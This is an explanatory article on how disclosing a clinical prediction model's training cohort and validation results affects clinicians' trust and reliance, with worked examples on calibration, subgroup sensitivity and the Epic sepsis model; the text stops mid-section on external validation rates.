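# How Disclosing a Medical Prediction Model's Training and Validation Affects Clinicians' Trust

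## What can clinicians be told about a prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's diagnosis, risk or outcome from data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The PREDICT model, for example, estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will survive five years. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and note that very few models reach routine use.

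Clinicians who see a model's predictions have usually had no part in building it. Many hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. One such company, the American firm Epic Systems, holds 41% of the inpatient market for these records. It trains models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to its customers, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). A nurse or doctor sees a number on a screen but cannot inspect the calculation behind it. One common remedy is disclosure, which means telling clinicians whose data the model was trained on and how well it performed on patients from elsewhere.

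### From training to the bedside

A hypothetical model can show what there is to disclose. Suppose two university hospitals want to predict which patients on their general wards will deteriorate, meaning that they get worse in a way that raises their risk of complications and death. Developers need an event they can count, commonly death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) uses that definition and reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate.

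The two hospitals gather the records of 60,000 past patients for the model to learn from. These patients are the training cohort, and 3,000 of them (5%) deteriorated. An algorithm searches the records for combinations of breathing rate, blood pressure, age and blood results that preceded deterioration, and produces a formula that gives any new patient a risk of deteriorating between 0 and 100%. Representation is how far the training cohort includes patients like the current one. It is good for a man of 60 but thin for a woman of 88, because only 600 of the 60,000 patients were older than 85.

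The developers next measure discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who deteriorate above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), or concordance index. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

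The invented model reaches an AUC of 0.84 on its own training cohort. That figure overstates how well the model would perform on other patients, because a formula can fit chance patterns in the data that will not recur. This is called overfitting. Internal validation estimates the size of the overstatement without any new patients. One common method is bootstrapping. The developers draw a random sample from the 60,000 records, with repeats allowed, build a new model on the sample, and compare its AUC there with its AUC on the full set of records. They repeat this several hundred times and subtract the average gap from the original AUC. Here the average gap is 0.03, which leaves an AUC of 0.81.

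External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or periods not covered by its training data. For example, a district hospital in another region might run the model on 20,000 of its own patients and find an AUC of 0.78. A modest fall from the original AUC is unremarkable, but the size of the fall varies a good deal between real models. Patel and colleagues pooled the external studies of Epic's deterioration index and found an AUC of 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. For Epic's sepsis model they found 0.65, below the company's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results also differ between neighbouring hospitals. Edelson and colleagues tested the deterioration index at seven hospitals in one Connecticut health system and found AUCs from 0.73 to 0.86.

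When the district hospital starts using the model, its staff may hear that it "has been validated". Collins and colleagues call that phrase unhelpful and arguably misleading, because it means only that someone did a validation study. Many models perform poorly in their validation studies.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

An AUC of 0.78 leaves open whether the stated risks are right. That is a matter of model calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. With good model calibration, about 10 in every 100 patients given a risk of 10% go on to deteriorate. The district hospital's results, scaled down to 1,000 patients and three levels of risk, look like this:

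| Patients | Risk given by the model | Deteriorations predicted | Deteriorations observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 6 | 3 (0.5%) |
| 300 | 8% | 24 | 12 (4%) |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 (10%) |
| 1,000 in all | | 50 | 25 |

The model ranks patients well, since those with higher predicted risks did deteriorate more often, but every predicted risk is twice as high as it should be. If the hospital halved the predicted risks, the AUC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the patients, which would stay the same.

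The error matters when someone acts on the predicted risk. Suppose the hospital sends its rapid response team to every patient with a risk of 5% or more. The team would visit 400 of every 1,000 patients using the model's figures, but only 100 using the correct ones.

The cause in this case is that 5% of patients deteriorated at the university hospitals but only 2.5% did at the district hospital. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, list this kind of difference among the usual reasons why a model overstates risk in a new place, and they give a real example of the harm. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had almost the same AUC in an external validation on two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE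 Framingham 206, because it overestimated their risk. NICE Framingham was the worse guide to treatment despite its slightly better AUC, so clinicians need to know a model's calibration as well as its AUC. Yet according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that calibration is the performance measure machine-learning studies most often omit.

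### Three kinds of information

The 88-year-old woman, now on a ward of the district hospital, has a predicted risk of 20%. Her doctor could receive three kinds of information about that number.

Clinicians can be told facts about the model as a whole, which are the same for every patient. For example, the model was trained on 60,000 adults at two university hospitals, had an AUC of 0.78 at the clinicians' own hospital, and overestimates risk there by a factor of two. A statement of suitability compares such facts with the individual patient. For a woman older than 85, clinicians might be told that only 1% of the training cohort was that old, so the model was trained on little data about people her age. An explanation of a single prediction lists what raised her predicted risk, such as a breathing rate of 26 and falling blood pressure.

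Disclosure covers the facts about the model and the statement of suitability. It does not cover explanations of single predictions, which have a large literature of their own and serve a different purpose. A developer can generate an explanation for a badly validated model as easily as for a good one, and a doctor can't tell from a plausible list of symptoms whether the predicted risk is double what it should be.

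The published information about eCARTv5, a deterioration model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, can be divided in the same way. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) gives facts about the whole model, which was trained on 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals in Illinois and externally validated at 21 hospitals in four other states, with an AUC of 0.83. In the prospective part of that validation, predicted risks agreed closely with observed rates at low scores but were too low at high scores. The paper also contains information that could be used in a statement of suitability. The researchers excluded people who never reached a general ward, such as those who stayed only in the emergency department, and they report AUCs by patient group, from 0.81 in heart failure to 0.91 in obstetric cases. The model does not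 explain individual predictions. Churpek and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for methods that would show clinicians which variables drive a patient's risk.

Their figures also show why representation and performance need separate reporting. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 0.2% of the training cohort, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients 0.1%. Yet of all the racial groups, the model had its lowest AUC among American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.814) and its highest among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (0.862). Thin representation is a reason to check how a model performs in a group, but performance there may be better or worse than in other groups. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested another deterioration index and also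 found worse performance for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

### Trust, perceived reliability and reliance

Perceived reliability is a clinician's own rating of how dependable a model's predictions are. Trust is a wider attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See in defining it as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A doctor may think a model is right nine times in ten and still be unwilling to rely on it when a patient's safety is at stake.

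Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's output. Researchers can count how often people accept the model's advice, or measure how far they shift their own estimates towards it. If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 4%, sees the model's estimate of 20% and settles on 12%, she has moved half the distance, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners who received advice from a validated cancer risk calculator gave it, on average, the same weight as their own judgement.

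Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect reliance, and a nurse who distrusts an alert may still have to call the response team because hospital policy requires it. The field's terms blur the difference between trust and reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) find in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that researchers measure "perceived trust" with questionnaires and "demonstrated trust" by watching what people do, so two experiments on trust may have measured different things.

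In an experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones, though that figure counts some unrecorded answers as rejections. The evidence is indirect, since a written recommendation differs from a predicted risk, but it suggests that clinicians' answers to a trust questionnaire may not show how they will act.

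### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, as when a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system raised no alarm.

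Wrong suggestions from an AI product can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was fake, and the researchers made its first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' confidence, so the size of the fall may be different in hospital practice.

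The opposite error is to reject a useful algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named one form of this error in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster, because they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after the same mistake. Clinicians may react similarly. In an endoscopy study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. But people are not always averse to algorithms. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* cites studies in which people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice, and others that found no difference.

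Clinicians may dismiss alerts for reasons other than prejudice against machines. Only 9% of the scores that crossed the lower of eCARTv5's two alert thresholds were followed by deterioration within 24 hours. A nurse on a ward that uses this threshold sees mostly false alarms, even though the model ranks patients well, and may start to dismiss alerts by reflex.

The evidence that clinicians learn a model's quality by working with it is poor. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which 48 physicians used a diagnostic system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Their trust fell slightly, but afterwards only six reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

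Disclosure is meant to give clinicians information that experience does not, and it can change their trust in several ways. Suppose the district hospital runs two models, one that did well in external validation and one that did badly. Its doctors know nothing about either and rate their trust in both at 4 out of 7. The hospital then gives them the training and validation facts for each model. If both ratings rise to 5, disclosure has raised trust even in the model that deserves less of it. If both fall to 3, it has lowered trust even in the model that could have helped. If the good model's rating rises to 5 and the poor model's falls to 3, trust has begun to follow quality, which researchers call calibrated trust. The average in that last case is still 4, so researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that disclosure had no effect.

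## How can calibrated trust be told apart from higher trust?

Clinicians can trust a model too much as well as too little, so more trust is not always better. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) therefore advises designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

Three terms describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable it is. Resolution is how much trust changes with a system's capability. A doctor who rates his trust in every model between 5 and 6 out of 10, whether its AUC is 0.60 or 0.85, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or situation. A doctor who trusts a hospital's deterioration model for a man of 60 but doubts it for a woman of 88 shows specificity. An experiment that compares a good model with a poor one mainly tests resolution.

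### Average trust and separation

Such an experiment produces four averages: clinicians' trust in the good model and in the poor one, each with and without disclosure. The average shift is the mean of the two ratings with disclosure minus their mean without it, and it shows whether disclosure raised trust. The change in separation shows whether trust moved closer to quality:

change in separation = (trust in good model − trust in poor model, with disclosure) − (trust in good model − trust in poor model, without disclosure)

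Suppose clinicians rate two models on a 10-point scale and, knowing nothing about either, give both 6.0. Researchers then try two formats for the same training and validation facts. The numbers are invented:

| | Good model | Poor model | Average shift | Change in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 6.0 | 6.0 | | |
| Format A | 7.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Format B | 6.7 | 4.6 | −0.35 | +2.1 |

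Format B is better than format A because it leads clinicians to trust the good model 2.1 points more than the poor one, even though it lowers average trust slightly. A comparison of average trust alone would favor format A, which makes clinicians trust a poor model more.

The formula subtracts the gap without disclosure because clinicians may be able to tell the good model from the poor one unaided. If the poor model often predicts a high risk for patients who look well, clinicians might rate it 5.0 and the good model 6.5 before disclosure. A gap of 1.5 points after disclosure would then be no improvement.

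Separation also has a weakness, described in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), in that it is only a relative measure. The 96 studies surveyed there usually compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. Clinicians who rate the good model 9.5 and the poor one 7.4 separate them by the same 2.1 points as under format B, but they may still trust the poor model far too much. No score on a trust scale corresponds to an AUC of 0.65. Researchers can get around this by asking clinicians a question with a right answer, such as how many of 100 patients flagged by the model will deteriorate, and comparing the answers with the validation results.

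Only two of the 96 studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed were medical. They excluded health papers that tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. Without knowing how good a system is, we can't tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. That count is generous, since some of the outcomes it is based on are only gains in diagnostic accuracy, which can occur without any change in trust.

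### What a single rating misses

Many experiments measure trust with one question, such as "How much do you trust this model?" Wischnewski and colleagues consider such ratings less reliable than validated questionnaires. A single rating also mixes different reasons for trust. Lee and See distinguish performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). They describe an experiment in which people rated their trust in an automated pasteurisation system on a separate scale for each. Changes in the system's performance affected the performance rating most, while the presence of a fault affected the process rating most.

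Frankly disclosing disappointing results from an external validation might lower doctors' trust in a model's performance but raise their trust in the people who published it. If a study measured trust on a single scale, the two changes could cancel out, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the doctors had ignored the information.

Asking more questions helps only if respondents can tell the questions apart. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked members of the British public to rate their trust in an AI prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and found that they had difficulty distinguishing the three. Even with many questions, a rating of the whole model does not measure specificity, because it cannot show whether a doctor trusts the model less for the 88-year-old than for the man of 60. Researchers therefore need ratings for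 individual patients as well.

### Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Clinicians who trust a model more may follow more of its advice without becoming better at recognising which advice is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the willingness to follow advice from the ability to recognise wrong advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse when people take advice.

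The central quantity is d′, pronounced "d prime". It measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who follows the same share of both has a d′ of zero, whether that share is 10% or 90%. The value rises as the person follows more of the correct advice or less of the wrong advice. The formula is:

d′ = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

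Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 60% becomes 0.25. A clinician who follows 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice therefore has a d′ of 0.59. Invented figures for the two formats might look like this:

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
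| No disclosure | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Format A | 85% | 70% | 0.51 |
| Format B | 78% | 35% | 1.16 |

Format A increases reliance on both correct and wrong advice, but d′ falls because the increase is larger for wrong advice. Format B reduces reliance on correct advice by two percentage points and reliance on wrong advice by much more, so d′ almost doubles.

A higher d′ does not guarantee better decisions. Results also depend on how often the model is right and on the clinician's general readiness to accept advice, which Berger and colleagues measure separately as response bias. Clinicians respond properly when they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. If 90% of the advice is correct, they do so 79.5% of the time with format A and 76.7% with format B, because accepting nearly everything works well when the model is that accurate. If only half of the advice is correct, the figures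 are 57.5% for format A and 71.5% for format B. Researchers therefore need to report both acceptance rates and the model's accuracy alongside d′.

Measuring calibrated trust also requires knowing what the clinician thought beforehand. A dermatologist who has already diagnosed melanoma is not relying on the AI when it gives the same diagnosis. Berger and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Across ten datasets, including four of skin cancer and colonoscopy diagnoses, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when it was correct and in 20% when it was wrong. People mostly kept their own answers, and these averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means that people only weakly distinguished the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

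Specialists can be worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. Dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice in 10% of cases, while those whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice in about 14%. By these counts, they could not tell which advice to take, although correct advice had slightly more influence than wrong advice on the researchers' overall measure of reliance. The AI was right in about 70% of these disagreements, so the dermatologists would have been more accurate if they had accepted its advice more often. Doing the same with a poor model would have made them less accurate.

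These calculations require advice that is plainly right or wrong, such as a diagnosis. A predicted risk of 20% is not wrong just because the patient recovers. For risk models, researchers can replace trust in the separation formula with the weight of advice, which is how far clinicians move their own estimate towards the model's. For example, if clinicians give both models a weight of 0.5 without disclosure, the separation is 0. If they give the good model 0.6 and the poor one 0.2 with disclosure, the separation rises to 0.4.

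### Trust and acceptance in the 21-vignette pilot

The pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues measured both trust and acceptance among 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, who judged 21 fictional cases. Its trust score was the average of participants' ratings of how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it.

Participants accepted about 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.98, or 1.08 excluding the unrecorded answers that the researchers counted as rejections, so participants could partly tell good advice from bad. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, after four correct ones. In one of the two series of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 out of 7 at that point. On its own, that drop would look like a healthy reaction to an error, but 16 of the 34 participants accepted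 the recommendation.

In an exploratory analysis, trust differed less between correct and wrong recommendations when participants thought the case was hard to diagnose. If that result holds up, clinicians are worst at spotting bad advice in cases they find hard, where they most need help.

The pilot is a limited test of calibrated trust. The researchers did not randomise which cases came with wrong advice, so some of the difference in trust may be due to the cases themselves. They also did not record what participants would have decided alone, so some participants who accepted the advice may have agreed with it already rather than relied on it. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, which rarely happens so quickly on a ward. Nurses also do not usually make such diagnoses independently. Participants were not told how the AI was trained or validated,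 so the pilot shows how well clinicians judged advice from its content, which is the baseline that disclosure would have to improve on.

Judging an AI's advice more accurately may not lead to better diagnoses. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), ten physicians judged whether an AI's output was right, and they were correct 61.5% of the time. Their own diagnoses were correct in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten physicians in a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20 physicians, the study could have detected only a large benefit.

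### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would vary both a model's real quality and what clinicians learn about it. Researchers would take two deterioration models with the same kind of output, one that did well in external validation and one that did badly. They would randomly assign each clinician to one model and to either no disclosure, disclosure in format A, or disclosure in format B, which makes six groups.

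A study of calibrated trust would have to disclose true facts about each model. Researchers could more easily show all clinicians the same predictions and give some a flattering description of the model and others a critical one. That would show whether clinicians respond to the description, but not whether they learn anything from true facts that they couldn't learn from the predictions alone.

Every clinician would estimate a patient's risk, see the model's prediction and then give a final estimate. The patients would be real past cases with known outcomes, and each model would make errors as often as it does in practice, unlike in the vignette pilot, where more than half of the recommendations were wrong. After the cases, clinicians would complete a trust questionnaire and estimate the model's performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making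 in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

The experiment would also need many clinicians. Suppose each group has 50, and ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points. In a comparison of one format with no disclosure, the margin of error is about 0.55 points for the average shift in trust but 1.1 points for the change in separation. Halving the larger margin would take four times as many clinicians. A small experiment can therefore detect a rise in trust but miss a change in separation of the same size.

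Researchers could recruit fewer clinicians by having each one rate both models, which removes the effect of some people being more trusting than others. But as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, seeing every version makes participants more aware of what the researchers are varying. A doctor who reads a good validation report next to a bad one can guess what the experiment is about, and would probably see only one of them on a ward.

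The study by Ventura and colleagues resembles this design, but its evidence is indirect because the 418 participants were lay people. Each judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. The researchers used five introductions to the AI, ranging from one with no examples to one that showed confident and unconfident predictions and warned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result. They combined these with five sets of cases on which the AI's accuracy differed.

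Only the warning about limitations reliably affected how closely trust matched the AI's performance, and only in ratings of single cases. Participants' calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did, so researchers who ignore the quality of the predictions could mistake its effect for an effect of disclosure. All the predictions came from a single model, and the warning concerned its sensitivity to altered images, not its training cohort or external validation. Two experiments with physicians tested other disclosures. One varied what they learned about a myeloma model's training cohort, and the other, a trial in primary care, varied how fully the researchers described a tool.

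## How much do training and validation facts reveal about one patient's prediction?

Everything the 88-year-old woman's doctor knows about the model, such as its AUC of 0.78 at the district hospital, describes groups of patients. The doctor has to work out what these facts mean for one woman with a predicted risk of 20%, and should change her trust in that prediction only to the extent that they are relevant to it.

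### Few similar patients in the training cohort

Having few patients from a group in the training data makes a model less accurate for that group if they differ from other patients in a way the model needs to learn. Suppose a breathing rate of 26 is alarming at age 60 but common among 88-year-olds with chronic lung disease. A model trained on 60,000 patients, only 600 of them very old, will mostly fit the pattern in younger patients. But if a breathing rate of 26 means the same at both ages, the model can learn its meaning from younger patients without becoming less accurate for older ones.

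*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the harmful pattern in a model that reads chest X-rays. The model did best in patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets tested, and worst in patients under 40, who made up between 6% and 32% of the datasets. The scarcity of younger patients in the data may not be the only reason for their low results. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms. It tends to be lower where a disease is rarer, and many chest diseases are rarer in the young.

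An experiment can separate these causes by changing only a group's share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained image and text models on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs was equally accurate in older patients whether they supplied all of the retraining data or none. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's poor results in that group reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

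Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the groups internally. A model converts each image into a list of numbers before classifying it. If images from two groups produce similar lists, a rule learned from one group also works for the other, but if the lists are far apart, the model needs examples from both. In their experiments, representation in the training data mattered more for groups whose lists were further apart. The starting models had already trained on a random sample of the same data, which included older patients, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work without any training examples from a group. It also didn't test models that use blood results and vital signs.

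A doctor who reads that only 1% of the training cohort was older than 85 should therefore treat the model's accuracy for this woman as unknown rather than poor, unless someone has published results for very old patients.

### Many similar patients and still a poor model

A model trained on thousands of patients like the current one can still mislead if their labels, the outcomes recorded for them, are wrong. For example, if hospitals record deterioration only when a doctor notices it, the model learns to predict the deterioration that doctors notice, and adding more patients with the same faulty labels will not correct this.

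A model can also learn to rely on the wrong information. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes one that detected hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 when tested on patients randomly held back from the same dataset, so the training cohort represented them about as well as it could. Researchers then compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched for age, sex, pain and similar characteristics, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched for details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how the hospital had handled the patients.

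Changes in medical practice can make a once accurate model wrong. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUC did not decline steadily over those years. Change can also be sudden. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts from a sepsis model at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

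Missing inputs can also make a prediction inaccurate. Epic's current model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, cannot produce accurate predictions in a patient's first hour at the hospital without a blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had to exclude patients who developed sepsis during that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at another. Clinicians would not have learned of any of these faults from a description of the training cohort's age, sex and ethnicity.

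### How an average can hide a subgroup

External validation can expose such faults because it compares predictions with what happened to patients, but the overall result mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose researchers validate a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have kidney disease, and 10% of patients have the outcome both among those with kidney disease and among those without it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags.

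| | Patients | With the outcome | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kidney disease | 9,700 | 970 | 873 | 90% |
| Kidney disease | 300 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 891 | 89.1% |

A clinician who sees only the bottom row learns that the model catches 89.1% of cases, but it catches only 60% of cases in patients with kidney disease. Even if the model had missed all 30 cases in that subgroup, its overall sensitivity would have been 87.3%.

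Reporting the subgroup separately helps, but 30 cases are too few for a precise estimate. With 18 of 30 detected, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The whole interval is below 90%, so the model very probably does worse in patients with kidney disease, but the doctor still can't tell whether it misses a quarter of cases or more than half. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 370 cases. To find that many, a validation study would need about 123,000 patients, including 3,700 with kidney disease.

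In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's current sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston. At an alert threshold of 25, the model's sensitivity was 62% overall but only 35% in patients younger than 34. That group had just 54 cases, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity is roughly 24% to 49%.

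The AUC was 0.87 in the youngest patients and 0.86 overall, so it did not reveal the model's low sensitivity in the youngest group. The model ranked these patients well but gave them low scores, so few of those with sepsis reached the threshold. In patients over 69, sensitivity was higher, at 67%, but the AUC was only 0.75. A disclosure that listed AUCs by age would have made the model look best for the youngest patients, whose sepsis it missed most often.

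Results by age or by sex can also miss a subgroup defined by several characteristics at once. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) compared models that used predictors such as age, blood pressure and Killip class, a grade of heart failure after a heart attack. The models performed similarly overall, but their calibration differed substantially between subgroups, most of which combined three or more characteristics.

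### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. A clinician who read those figures would have had little reason to doubt the model.

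Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

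The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to a difference in how sepsis was labeled. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on a definition of little clinical use. Clinicians therefore needed to know Epic's definition of sepsis, not the size of its training cohort, to judge its AUC.

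Later studies found that the first version's performance depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a test at nine hospitals in one network, where the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. In a 2026 study, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at four US health systems. So the developer's figures were about right for some hospitals and much too high for others.

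Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In the 2026 study of 227,091 encounters, the second version performed better than the first at all four systems. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study may also overstate the model's accuracy, because clinicians saw its alerts, and an alert can prompt the blood cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. The researchers considered a large effect unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

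Two other teams ran the second version silently, so that clinicians never saw its scores. Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version at the Boston-area hospitals, which belong to the Tufts Medicine system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally retrained one on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. Together, the three studies give a wide range of AUCs for one product:

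| How researchers measured the second version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Four health systems, one figure for each | 0.82, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, three definitions of sepsis | 0.85, 0.89, 0.94 |
| Mass General Brigham, only patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 |
| Tufts Medicine, highest score before sepsis or during the stay | 0.86 |
| Tufts Medicine, hourly predictions | 0.62 |

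The 0.75 comes from the same hospitals and definition of sepsis as the 0.89. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Almost none of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below a very sick person. A ward doctor sees the patients who stayed, so the 0.75 is more relevant to her.

The two Tufts figures differ because the researchers counted different things. The common method takes each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset if they developed sepsis and from the whole stay if they didn't. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes a model look better than it is, because clinicians don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. Their alternative checks, for each hour, whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. It gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared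 with six under the common method. Local retraining might have improved both results.

### How often researchers validate models elsewhere

Most clinical prediction models get less outside testing than Epic's. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a hospital that had not supplied training data, although the share had risen to about 24% in recent years.

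Other reviews report different rates:

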